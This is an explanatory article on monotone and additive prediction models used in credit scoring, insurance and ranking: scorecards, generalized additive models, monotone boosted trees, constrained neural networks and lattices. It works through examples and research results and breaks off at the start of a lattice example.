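# Why certifiable constrained models lost ground to unconstrained deep learning in industry

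## What is a certifiable constrained model, and what does it guarantee?

A certifiable constrained model is a prediction model that provably obeys a stated rule for every input it could receive. The rule often fixes the direction of an effect. For example, a credit score never falls when income rises, or an insurance price never falls when the number of past claims rises. Statisticians and engineers built such models for credit scoring, insurance pricing and the ranking of search results and advertisements. Builders fit an unconstrained model for accuracy alone. Search and advertising companies have largely moved to unconstrained deep neural networks, but it doesn't follow that lenders or insurers did the same.

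### Prediction models and how training fits them

A prediction model is a function that takes a fixed list of named inputs, such as income, age and number of missed payments, and returns an output, such as a score. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) describes two phases. In the learning phase, an algorithm produces the function from examples with known outcomes, and in the prediction phase, the function assigns outputs to new cases. The form of the model leaves some numbers open, and the algorithm searches for values that make the total loss small, where the loss measures how far the outputs are from the recorded outcomes. The loss depends only on the examples, so it does not directly limit what the function returns for other inputs.

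A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as "Is income below $40,000?" and "Has the applicant missed two or more payments?" Each path of answers ends in a leaf, which holds the output. Every applicant in the same leaf gets the same output, and the output jumps where an answer changes.

Gradient-boosted trees combine many small trees. Training fits one tree, fits another to the remaining errors, and repeats this for many rounds. An applicant's score is the sum of the values in the leaves where the applicant lands. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes a widely used system of this kind. It reports that 17 of the 29 winning entries published on the competition site Kaggle's blog in 2015 used XGBoost, and 11 used deep neural networks.

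A deep neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Deep networks transformed work on images and text, but their advantage is less clear on tabular data (rows and named columns). *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, neural networks and a foundation model (a large model trained once and reused for many tasks) on 3,030 tabular datasets and found no dominant winner.

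### How companies measure a model

AUC measures how well a model ranks past cases. It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case, such as a borrower who defaulted, above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 0.75 means the model orders three in four such pairs correctly, and 1 means it orders every pair correctly.

In an A/B test, a company measures a change by splitting live users at random into two groups, showing each group a different version of the system, and comparing the results. *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026) reports a typical case from advertising, a seven-day test in which half the traffic went to the existing ad-ranking model and half to the same model with extra information about each user. The share of ads that users clicked rose by 2.13%, with an 80% confidence interval from 1.55% to 3.17%.

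Platforms with over ten million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 such tests a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 experts. A typical test lasts between three days and three months, so companies use short-run results to predict the long-run outcomes they care about.

AUC and A/B test results are averages over the cases that occurred, while a guarantee covers every case that could occur. Two models can therefore match on both measures even though only one has a guarantee.

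### Monotone and additive models

Write x for an applicant's list of inputs and f(x) for the score. The model is monotone increasing in input i if the following holds for every possible pair x and x′:

if x and x′ differ only in input i, and x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ, then f(x′) ≥ f(x).

For a monotone decreasing model, the last inequality is reversed. The score may stay flat as the input rises, as long as it never moves in the wrong direction.

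A model is additive if its score is a sum of separate contributions, one from each input, as in a generalized additive model. Raising income from $50,000 to $60,000 then changes the score by the same amount for every applicant, whatever their other inputs are. An additive model need not be monotone, but it is easy to check because one curve shows income's entire effect on the score.

### A loan example with two inputs

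A lender's model might use yearly income and the number of missed payments. Every score starts at 600, and two small trees adjust it. The first adds 40 points if income is at least $40,000. The second adds 30 points for fewer than two missed payments. For two or more, it subtracts 20 points if income is below $60,000 and 70 points if income is $60,000 or higher.

| Missed payments | Income under $40,000 | $40,000 to $59,999 | $60,000 or more |
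|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 630 | 670 | 670 |
| 2 or more | 580 | 620 | 570 |

An applicant with two missed payments and an income of $55,000 scores 620. If the same person earned $65,000, the score would be 570. With a cut-off of 600, the lender would refuse the loan only at the higher income.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the lender trained the model on 100,000 past loans, of which 2,000 fell into the leaf worth −20 and only 40 into the leaf worth −70. A few unlucky defaults among those 40 borrowers can pull that leaf's value down, and 40 records in 100,000 hardly affect overall accuracy. A monotonicity constraint rules out the drop. If training minimises squared error under that constraint, the best value for both leaves is the average over all 2,040 records, about −21, so the applicant scores 619 at either income.

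The same fault appears in models trained on real data. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) trained models that used college grades and an entrance test score to predict whether law students would pass the bar exam. Even with about 19,000 training examples and only two inputs, a neural network and boosted trees both rated some students lower for having better grades. At one entrance test score, the network rated a grade average of 2.7 above one of 3.5. On records of Taiwanese credit card users, an unconstrained additive model predicted fewer defaults among people five to six months behind on their bills than among people two to three months behind. Only 122 training examples were of people three or more months behind.

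A flexible model can miss a general rule because its training data are thin or because it is used in a new setting. *TensorFlow Lattice* (Gupta, Pfeifer and You, 2017) gives the example of a flexible model that recommends cafés. If the model is fitted to users in Tokyo, where cafés are close together, it can miss the rule that nearer is better, and in Texas it will sometimes rank the farther café higher.

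A tester who raised the income of a few thousand applicants on file by $10,000 each would probably find the lender's fault, but no finite set of tests can show that a model has no such fault. Any list of tests contains finitely many incomes, so it leaves a gap between two neighbouring ones, say $61,200 and $61,300. If a model passes every test on the list, someone could add a small tree that subtracts 50 points inside that gap and does nothing outside it. The altered model would give the same answer on every test but violate monotonicity.

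If each input has finitely many values, trying every combination can prove that a guarantee holds. This soon becomes impractical, since twenty inputs with ten values each make 10²⁰ combinations. The alternative is to use the model's internal structure. The lender's two trees divide all possible applicants into the six cells of the table, so comparing the six numbers in those cells shows whether the guarantee holds for every applicant.

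### Built in, proved or only tested

The strongest assurance comes from the form of the model. If the score is a weighted sum and the software allows no negative weight on income, no training data can produce a score that falls as income rises. XGBoost's documentation describes a setting that puts the same kind of constraint on trees. A large model that sums such parts also has the property, because a sum of functions that never fall never falls either. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) requires a proof of this kind, often one line long, for every component admitted into a credit score.

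Such a proof covers the mathematics but not the code a company runs. Sharma and Wehrheim tested ten models from LightGBM, a boosted-tree library, with its monotone setting switched on, and found violations of monotonicity in two.

A developer can also train a model freely and prove the property afterwards. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) does this for ReLU networks. The slope of the score with respect to income depends only on which units are active, so a solver can search the possible activation patterns for the lowest slope. If that slope is zero or more, the network is monotone over the whole range of inputs. If the check fails, the developer increases a training penalty on downward slopes and tries again. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) also uses a solver, which returns a violating pair of inputs whenever one exists.

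The difficulty is computing time. Liu and colleagues call an exact solution impractical when the solver has around a thousand on-or-off variables, although a cruder bound is sometimes enough for a proof. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, explains why no general shortcut is likely. For any logical formula of a standard type, one can quickly build a ReLU network that is monotone exactly when no assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula. Checking monotonicity, a co-NP-complete problem, is therefore at least as hard as showing that such a formula cannot be satisfied, and every known method for doing that can take exponential time in the worst case. Wurm regards models that are monotone by construction as a reasonable response, since they replace a hard search with a rule about the model's form.

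Testing gives the weakest assurance. Sharma and Wehrheim applied three testing methods to 90 models, with a limit of about 1,000 tests per method and model. The methods found violations in 68, 58 and 42 models, and even the best method missed nine models in which another found a violation. Charts that vary one input at a time can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that, around one record in a dataset on reoffending, a network's output moved the right way when each relevant input changed alone but rose when several of them were lowered together.

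A property is certifiable only if the model's builders can prove it, either from the model's form or by a check after training. Like testing, a training penalty on downward slopes is not enough without a later proof, because it discourages violations only at the points sampled in training. Post hoc explanations such as SHAP describe a model's outputs but do not supply a proof either.

### What the guarantee leaves out

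A monotone model can be useless. One that gives every applicant a score of 600 satisfies the definition perfectly.

The guarantee also covers only what is in the specification, the precise statement of the property. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, give the example of an additive model that predicts default from the number of payments 30 to 59 days late and the number more than 60 days late. The model is monotone in both inputs, but it assigns a default probability of 0.5 to a borrower with one payment of each kind and 0.4 to a borrower with two of the later kind. The first borrower could lower the predicted probability by leaving the less overdue payment unpaid for another month. To exclude this, the specification needs a further rule that compares the two inputs.

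The guarantee is also limited to comparisons between cases that "differ only in input i". A person who changes jobs for higher pay may also have less time with their current employer, and if the model uses both inputs, their score can fall without violating the guarantee.

Monotonicity also does not guarantee that groups are treated fairly. Wang and Gupta consider a model for school funding that never favours a richer school over a poorer one in the same state. Across the country, richer schools may still receive funding more often if more of them are in states with high funding rates. They add that inputs that look harmless can correlate with sensitive ones and reintroduce discrimination.

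### What "losing ground" can mean

A company may have used constrained models for years and then replaced them, tried and rejected them, or never adopted them. Replacement suggests that the company valued something about the new model more than the guarantee. Rejection after a trial suggests that the constrained models were less accurate, were slower or required more work. If a company never adopted them, perhaps nobody there wanted the guaranteed property, or nobody could state it for the company's data.

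It also matters which constraint a company gave up. A lender that moves from an additive model to monotone boosted trees gives up additivity but keeps the guarantee about direction. Tan describes monotone boosting as the de facto standard in credit modelling, and holds that in regulated scoring a model that violates monotonicity is inadmissible "regardless of its predictive accuracy". An advertising platform that picks its ranking model by A/B test may have no comparable rule. Whether constrained models lost ground therefore has to be established separately for each industry and each property.

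## How do scorecards and generalized additive models work?

A credit scorecard is a table of points. For each input, such as income or past late payments, the lender finds the applicant's range, reads off the points, and adds them to a starting score. The points come from logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. A generalized additive model also adds up one contribution per input, but each contribution can follow a curve as the input changes.

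### From loan records to points

Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, built two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers and published the full points tables. The scorecards predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days or more behind on payments. They were built to study whether scorecards count as AI under the EU's AI Act, but the method is the usual one in retail lending.

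The developer first cuts each input into ranges, known as bins. Monthly income, for example, becomes five bins plus one for borrowers whose income is missing. Developers commonly put at least 5% of the records in every bin and require risk to move in one direction from bin to bin. Binning also makes a scorecard more stable, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023).

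Each bin then gets a number called its weight of evidence (WoE):

WoE = ln(share of all good borrowers who are in the bin ÷ share of all defaulters who are in the bin)

The training data covered 105,000 borrowers, of whom 7,018 defaulted. In a first trial split of income into ranges, the lowest range (up to 2,692 a month) contained 13.1% of the non-defaulters and 17.6% of the defaulters, so its weight of evidence (WoE) was ln(0.131 ÷ 0.176), or about −0.30. A WoE of zero means average risk, a positive WoE means lower risk than average, and a negative WoE means higher risk.

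Logistic regression combines these numbers into the odds of repayment, where odds of 20 to 1 mean 20 borrowers repay for each one who defaults:

ln(odds) = b + w₁·WoE₁ + w₂·WoE₂ + …

Training chooses the constant b and the weights w. The weights are needed because inputs overlap. Many borrowers who have been 60 days late have also been 30 days late, so adding both WoE values in full would count much of the same evidence twice.

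Finally, the developer decides how many points should double the odds. Poretschkin and Naeven chose 20, so a bin earns (20 ÷ ln 2) × w × WoE points, or 28.85 × w × WoE. For the share of credit limits in use, the published points imply a weight of about 0.67. The bin with the lowest use has a WoE of 1.336, and 28.85 × 0.67 × 1.336 gives 26 points.

To read a score as a probability, the lender also has to set the odds for one score. In an example from the documentation of Toad, a software library for scorecards, 600 points means odds of 50 to 1. With 20 points per doubling, 580 means 25 to 1 and 620 means 100 to 1.

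### One applicant's score

For example, an applicant might earn 4,200 a month, use 70% of their credit limits, have one mortgage, and have paid 30 to 59 days late once. The scorecard with hand-made bins starts from 600 and assigns this applicant the following points.

| Input | Applicant's value | Points | Best possible | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limits in use | 70% | −15 | 26 | 41 |
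| Payments 30–59 days late | 1 | −14 | 8 | 22 |
| Monthly income | 4,200 | −2 | 5 | 7 |
| Payments 60–89 days late | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Payments 90 or more days late | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Property loans | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The points sum to −19, so the score is 581. The last column shows that the applicant lost 41 points for heavy use of credit limits, 22 for the late payment and 7 for the modest income. US lenders must by law tell refused applicants the main reasons, and they can take them from such a table without a separate explanation method. But the size of each loss depends on the choice of baseline. Measured against an average borrower (zero points), credit use and the late payment count almost equally, at 15 and 14 points.

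The table also shows that without the late payment, the applicant would score 22 points higher, at 603. Those 22 points multiply the odds of repayment by 2^(22/20), or about 2.1.

A drawback of bins is that the score jumps at their edges. A borrower who uses 30% of their credit limits gets 16 points, while one who uses 31% gets none. In the second scorecard, a decision tree chose the bins and split credit use into ten ranges instead of five. This hardly changed accuracy on the held-out borrowers, with an AUC of 0.8517 compared with 0.8502 for the hand-made version.

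### Replacing the steps with curves

The statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, introduced a model in which each input has its own smooth curve:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a loan is the probability of default. The constant b sets the overall level, and fᵢ is the shape function of input i. The link function g converts the outcome to a scale on which the inputs' contributions can be added. For a probability p, it is usually the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which can take any value, so the predicted probability always stays between 0 and 1. The model is ordinary logistic regression if every shape function is a straight line, and a scorecard if every one is a step function.

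Hastie and Tibshirani had a statistical reason for using one curve per input. A smoother estimates the outcome at a point from nearby records. With many inputs, few records are close on all of them, so the smoother must average either very few records or distant ones. Along a single input, there are usually enough nearby records.

They fitted the curves by a procedure called backfitting. For a numerical outcome it runs as follows:

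1. Set b to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Pick an input. For each record, subtract b and the current contributions of all the other inputs from the outcome. What remains is the part that this input still has to explain.
3. Smooth these remainders against the input, for example by fitting a short line through the neighbouring records at each value. The result is the input's new curve.
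4. Do the same for the next input, using the updated curves.
5. After the last input, start again with the first, and stop when the total squared error no longer falls.

The repetition matters when inputs are correlated. Suppose a lender has ten loans. The five borrowers who had missed a payment before each lost the lender $1,000, and the other five lost it nothing, so the average loss is $500. Five borrowers had high card balances, and four of them had also missed a payment, but the balances themselves had no effect on losses. If backfitting starts with card balances, their curve is +$300 for high and −$300 for low, because the high-balance loans lost more on average. Missed payments then get ±$320. On the second pass the two curves become ±$108 and ±$435, and on the third ±$39 and ±$477. They approach the correct split of zero and ±$500.

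For yes-or-no outcomes, an outer loop converts the outcomes into adjusted values on the log-odds scale, runs weighted backfitting on those values, and repeats until the fit stops improving. In data on 306 breast cancer patients, replacing straight lines with curves lowered the deviance, a measure of misfit, from 328.75 to about 308. The curves used about twice as many effective parameters as the straight lines.

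### What a sum can and cannot represent

An input's effect on an additive score does not depend on the other inputs, so one graph per input describes the whole model. The same change in score can shift the probability by different amounts, depending on where the probability starts. For example, a change that doubles the odds of default raises a 5% probability to 9.5% and a 40% probability to 57%.

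An additive model cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on another. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, found one in data on pneumonia deaths. Risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest. The invented risk scores below follow the same pattern and are shown beside the additive fit that minimizes squared error when the four groups are equally large.

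| | True score, no cancer | True score, cancer | Additive fit, no cancer | Additive fit, cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0 | 4 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| Older | 2 | 3 | 1.25 | 3.75 |

The additive model has to use one age effect for everyone, so it adds 0.5 for older patients in both columns, even though the true score falls with age among cancer patients. More data would not help, because no sum of an age term and a cancer term can match the four true scores.

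### Pair terms, boosted trees and neural networks

A GA2M, or generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, adds terms that depend on two inputs:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Training first fits the best model without pairs. It then ranks all pairs by how much of the remaining error they could explain and keeps the top few, using tests on held-out data to choose how many. In the pneumonia model, 46 inputs gave 1,035 possible pairs, and the final model used 10 of them. People can still inspect the whole model because each pair term can be drawn as a heat map. However, additivity holds only for inputs that are in no pair.

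The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, is a widely used model of this type. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) explains that EBM uses gradient boosting, except that each tree may use only one input. In each round, the algorithm adds a small tree for every input in turn. This order stops the model from attributing the whole effect of two correlated inputs to just one of them. The trees for a single input, for example income, add up to a function of that input alone, which the software can store as a look-up table. Pair terms come from trees that use two inputs. The procedure runs on several random subsamples and averages the resulting curves. On common benchmarks, EBM's accuracy is close to XGBoost's.

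Neural additive models give each input its own small neural network, which learns a curve for that input, and add up the outputs. The networks are trained together. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) lists several later variants, including one whose curves share a set of building blocks so the model can handle more inputs. All of them keep the additive formula and change only how training finds the curves.

### The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data

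Caruana and colleagues revisited a problem from a large mid-1990s project, which had tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

Another method in the project produced readable rules, and one of them was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. A model that used this pattern to decide on admission could have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home. The researchers knew how to correct the way the networks handled asthma, but they chose logistic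 regression instead because they could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks contained.

The 2015 study used records of 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. It trained on 9,847 and tested on the other 4,352.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many trees averaged) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
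| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The second column comes from a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, with 195,901 training patients and 3,956 inputs. Additivity did not reduce accuracy much on either task. However, the comparison leaves out neural networks, which in the 1990s had beaten logistic regression on the pneumonia dataset by about 0.02, slightly more than the additive model with pairs did.

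The additive model learned the same asthma pattern, but showed it as a separate term with a negative value. An expert could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions overall. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also looked suspicious because they too lowered the predicted risk. The heart-rate curve revealed a fault in the records. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

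Additivity made these errors easy to find for someone who knew that asthma is dangerous, but it did not prevent any of them. Deleting the asthma term might not fully fix the model, since correlated inputs such as chronic lung disease can carry part of the same pattern.

### Curves that are too jagged to check

This kind of inspection works best on simple terms such as asthma, which has only two values and an effect whose direction is obvious. Curves for continuous inputs are harder to judge. In the pneumonia model, risk jumped at age 67 and again at 86, and fell after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, though the second jump could also be an artefact. The fall after 100 was probably noise. Experts can easily think of an explanation for almost any bump, so their approval of such a curve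 is weak evidence that it is right.

Koike argues that the curves and heat maps of current additive models are often too irregular for practitioners to compare meaningfully with what they know. The number of plots adds to the problem, since EBM's default setting allows five pair terms per input, or up to 230 heat maps for the 46 pneumonia inputs. Zhao and Welsch (2026) similarly object in *FlagGAM* that flexible curves do not necessarily yield short rules such as "risk rises when this laboratory value exceeds a threshold". Their model allows at most one low and one high cut-off for each numerical input in classification tasks, which makes it similar to a scorecard. On a German credit dataset, its AUC was 0.775, compared with 0.758 for logistic regression and 0.792 for an EBM without pair terms.

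Koike's proposal, the bivariate additive model (BAM), restricts the pair terms instead. The score is a constant plus a few terms, each a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs. Eight numbers describe a term: its height, the two coordinates of its centre, its angle, and four widths, since the slope can differ on each side. Training also chooses the inputs, starting each term with a weighted mix of all of them and gradually concentrating the weights until two remain, or one if the same input is chosen twice. Because the result depends on the random starting point, Koike trained each model ten times and kept the version with the lowest training loss.

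The table compares a BAM of 15 terms with other models on six datasets. For the first three, lower numbers are better.

| Dataset and measure | Linear or logistic regression | EBM without pairs | BAM | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices, error | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bike rentals, error | 141.9 | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| Wine quality, error | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
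| Titanic survival, AUC | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Adult income, AUC | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes, AUC | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

Koike describes BAM as comparable to standard additive models, which seems slightly generous. It did much better on bike rentals, where interactions are strong, but worse than the EBM without pairs on four of the other five datasets. On diabetes it did no better than logistic regression. Its lead on the Titanic data is well within the variation between test runs. The case for BAM depends mostly on whether experts find more faults using 15 simple plots than using a larger number of jagged ones, which Koike did not test.

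### Why additive models need not be monotone

The formula of an additive model doesn't restrict whether its curves rise or fall. Hastie and Tibshirani mention a smoother that forces a curve to be monotone, but as an option for particular inputs. A scorecard needs a positive regression weight for each input as well as monotone bins, because a negative weight would reverse the order of all the points for that input.

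Additivity makes monotonicity easy to check because each input can be checked separately. Excluding missing incomes, the scorecard above has 1,200 possible combinations of bins, but 15 comparisons between neighbouring bins are enough to check them all. Fourteen go in the expected direction. The exception is in property loans, where applicants get −3 points for none, 3 for one or two, −1 for three, and −8 for four or more. Poretschkin and Naeven deliberately exempted zero loans from the monotonicity rule, since a lender may know less about applicants who have never had a loan.

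They also exempted missing incomes. A blank income gets 2 points because borrowers with no recorded income defaulted less often than average (5.5% against 6.7%). The applicant with an income of 4,200 gets −2 points and could gain four by leaving the field blank.

Pair terms complicate the check. Even if the income curve rises everywhere, a term for income and age may fall steeply enough at some ages to outweigh it. BAM's hills rise on one side and fall on the other, and Koike leaves monotone shapes to future work. If a model stores its pairs as look-up tables, a proof still takes little computation. For each step up in income, one adds the change in the income curve to the worst possible change in each pair term that contains income, and the total must never be negative. The worst cases can be found separately because each pair term brings in only one other input. When many inputs interact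 at once, the model can't be split up this way.

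## How can a model be guaranteed monotone when its inputs interact?

When inputs interact, the effect of income can differ at every combination of the other inputs, so checking one curve per input is not enough. The score must not fall as income rises, whatever the values of the other inputs. The four main ways to ensure this are to restrict how decision trees grow, to allow only non-negative weights in a neural network, to order the values in an interpolated table (a lattice), and to train an ordinary network and check it afterwards with a solver.

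### Boosted trees

A sum of monotone trees is monotone, so boosting software only has to make each tree monotone. For a score that should rise with income, it typically works as follows:

1. For each possible split on income, compute the values that the lower-income and higher-income groups would get. If the lower-income group would get the higher value, reject the split.
2. After accepting an income split, set a limit between the two values. No later leaf on the lower-income side may go above it, and no later leaf on the higher-income side may go below it.
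3. Pass the limit down through all later splits, including splits on other inputs, and cut back any leaf value that would cross it.

The limits are needed because inputs can interact. Without the limits, a later split on job tenure could give a lower-income leaf a higher value than the matching higher-income leaf.

The user needs only one extra setting. XGBoost's documentation page *Monotonic Constraints* gives the example (1, −1) for an output that should rise with the first input and fall with the second. It also warns that the constraint can rule out every available split, leaving some trees shallower than necessary.

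The boosting library LightGBM traditionally set the limit halfway between the two values. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, show that this is stricter than necessary. Their example has two abstract inputs, which could be income and job tenure. The first split gives lower earners 0.3 and higher earners 0.6. The second splits the higher earners by tenure, giving 0.5 to those with short tenure and 0.8 to those with long tenure. The third splits the lower earners in the same way, and the data support 0.7 for those with long tenure.

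LightGBM's rule caps that last leaf at 0.45. A looser rule caps it at 0.5, the lowest value on the higher-income side. But a lower earner with long tenure who gets a raise moves to the leaf worth 0.8, not the one worth 0.5, so monotonicity requires a cap of only 0.8. The last leaf can therefore keep its value of 0.7. Working out these exact caps can double the computing time in extreme cases.

An income split near the top of a tree also limits almost every leaf below it, and the usual measure of a split's benefit leaves out this effect. Auguste and colleagues therefore reduce the measured benefit of monotone splits near the top. At one setting of their penalty, the algorithm avoids such splits in the first two levels, counts half their benefit in the third and counts three-quarters in the fourth. On 48,842 census records, the looser caps and the penalty together reduced the loss by up to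 1% early in training, but by only about 0.1% at its lowest point, presumably because later trees can make up for most of what an overly strict cap leaves out.

CatBoost, another boosting library, builds the tree first and then puts the leaf values in order. All splits at the same depth test the same condition, so a tree with L conditions has 2^L leaves. *DISSOLVR* (2026), which uses CatBoost to predict how well substances dissolve, explains that when two leaves differ only by an increase in a constrained input, their values must be in the order the constraint requires. CatBoost adjusts the leaf values to satisfy all these inequalities at once, which adds little training time for shallow trees.

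These guarantees still depend on correct code, as the faulty LightGBM models showed. The H2O library has an internal consistency check for constrained trees, but it is off by default, according to the documentation page *monotone_constraints*.

### Networks with non-negative weights

A ReLU network is monotone in income if no weight on any path from income to the output is negative. A rise in income then never lowers any weighted sum on those paths, and ReLU's output never falls when its input rises. To keep a weight non-negative during training, software can store an unrestricted number and use its square or absolute value as the weight.

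The drawback is that such a network's output is always convex, which means that its slope can grow as an input rises but can never shrink. This is because ReLU is convex and never decreases, so applying it to a non-negative sum of convex functions gives another convex function. The effect of income on credit risk often shrinks as income rises, since an extra $10,000 matters more to someone earning $30,000 than to someone earning $300,000.

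A larger network doesn't help. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) shows this with the square root. For inputs between 0 and 1, every ReLU network with non-negative weights misses √x by at least 1/8 somewhere. The straight line x + 1/8 already does as well as any such network can.

A ReLU network with non-negative weights must be convex, and raising one input can never weaken the effect of another. *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves that such networks cannot even approximate the larger of two inputs, although that function is monotone and convex. Suppose a loan score depends on the higher of two partners' incomes. A small raise for the higher earner increases the score, but the same raise has no effect once the other partner's income overtakes theirs. The network can represent inputs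 that reinforce each other, but not inputs that substitute for each other as the two incomes do.

One remedy is to use units that level off at both ends, such as a threshold unit, which outputs 0 below some value and 1 above it. Networks with non-negative weights and enough threshold units can approximate any continuous monotone function. Ordinary training needs a nonzero slope, so practical versions replace the threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) describes two disadvantages: the curve is almost flat at both ends, which slows training, and the network's output stays within fixed bounds, so it cannot continue a trend beyond the data.

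### Min-max networks and later designs

In 1998, Joseph Sill proposed a different remedy, the min-max network. Its first layer computes weighted sums with non-negative weights and groups them. The second layer takes the largest value in each group, and the output is the smallest of those. A maximum bends the function upwards and a minimum bends it downwards, so together they can approximate any continuous monotone function. For √x, the smaller of 2x + 1/16 and 2x/3 + 5/16 is never off by more than 1/16, which is half the best possible error of a ReLU network with non-negative weights.

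In Sill's version, a single weighted sum determines the output for any input, so each training example adjusts only that sum. Recent versions use smooth approximations of the maximum and minimum, in which every sum contributes to the output. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) shows that the smooth version is still guaranteed monotone, because its slope is a weighted average of positive slopes. However, it lacks the original's direct formula for the input at which the output reaches a given level. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026) uses another smooth form, with a setting that brings it as close to the original as the designer wants.

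Sartor and colleagues show that ReLU networks can escape the convexity limit without a maximum or minimum. Their first method alternates ReLU with its mirror image, which rises and then stays flat. Applying one after the other gives a ramp that is flat at both ends, and larger weights steepen it towards a threshold. Four layers are enough to approximate any continuous monotone function. The second method uses ReLU throughout but requires every weight to be zero or negative. Each layer then reverses the direction of the effect, and four reversals restore it.

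These results also help explain why a 2023 design by Runje and Shankaranarayana worked well with only a few layers. That design divides each layer's units among three activation functions, and Sartor and colleagues suggest that one of the three may be unnecessary.

Monotone networks can also help prove that physical systems are safe. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) consider systems such as road traffic, where more cars now never lead to fewer cars later. They train a monotone network to give every state of the system a danger score. To prove safety, they must show that starting states score below a threshold, that unsafe states score above it, and that no step takes the system from below the threshold to above it. Because the system and the score are both monotone, the worst case in any block of states lies at an extreme corner,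 so a finite number of checks covers every state. The method certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables, but it requires knowing beforehand that the real system is monotone.

### How large a monotone network has to be

A network restricted to non-negative weights may need to be much deeper or larger. Mikulincer and Reichman give a small example in which the output should be 0 at (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 1 at (1, 1). These values are consistent with monotonicity, because none of the three points is at least as high as another on both inputs, but a two-layer threshold network with non-negative weights cannot produce them. Any unit that is active at (1, 1) is also active at (2, 0) or (0, 2), so the outputs at those two points add up to at least 1 rather than 0. With unrestricted weights, two layers are always enough to fit a finite dataset.

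Four layers are enough for monotone threshold networks, however many inputs there are. In the best earlier construction, the number of layers grew with the number of inputs. The number of units can still be enormous. For d inputs, an allowed error of ε and a function whose slope is at most L, the construction uses

(d + 2) × (L√d ÷ ε)^d units.

With ten inputs, a slope of at most 1 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ units. It describes one way to build the network, so a particular function may need far fewer.

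Mikulincer and Reichman also prove that, for one family of monotone functions, a threshold network with non-negative weights needs exponentially many units in the number of inputs, while an ordinary threshold network needs only polynomially many. The proof adapts a classic result that logic circuits without NOT gates must sometimes be exponentially larger than circuits with them, even when the function they compute is monotone.

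Bakaev and colleagues find a similar gap in depth. Their example works like a backlog at a service desk, where each day's backlog is the previous day's plus that day's new cases minus that day's capacity, or zero if the result is negative. A ReLU network with non-negative weights needs n hidden layers to compute the backlog after n days exactly, while an unrestricted network can do it with two.

These worst-case results show that restricting the signs of the weights can rule out compact models of a monotone relationship. They do not establish that credit or ranking data contain such functions.

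### A lattice with two inputs

A lattice stores the model's output at the points of a regular grid and interpolates between them. The simplest one for two inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, has four corner values. Write θ₁₀ for the output when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, and suppose the values are

θ₀₀ = 0.1, θ₀₁ = 0.4, θ₁₀ = 0.3, θ₁₁ = 0.9.

For any other point, the output is a weighted average of the corners:

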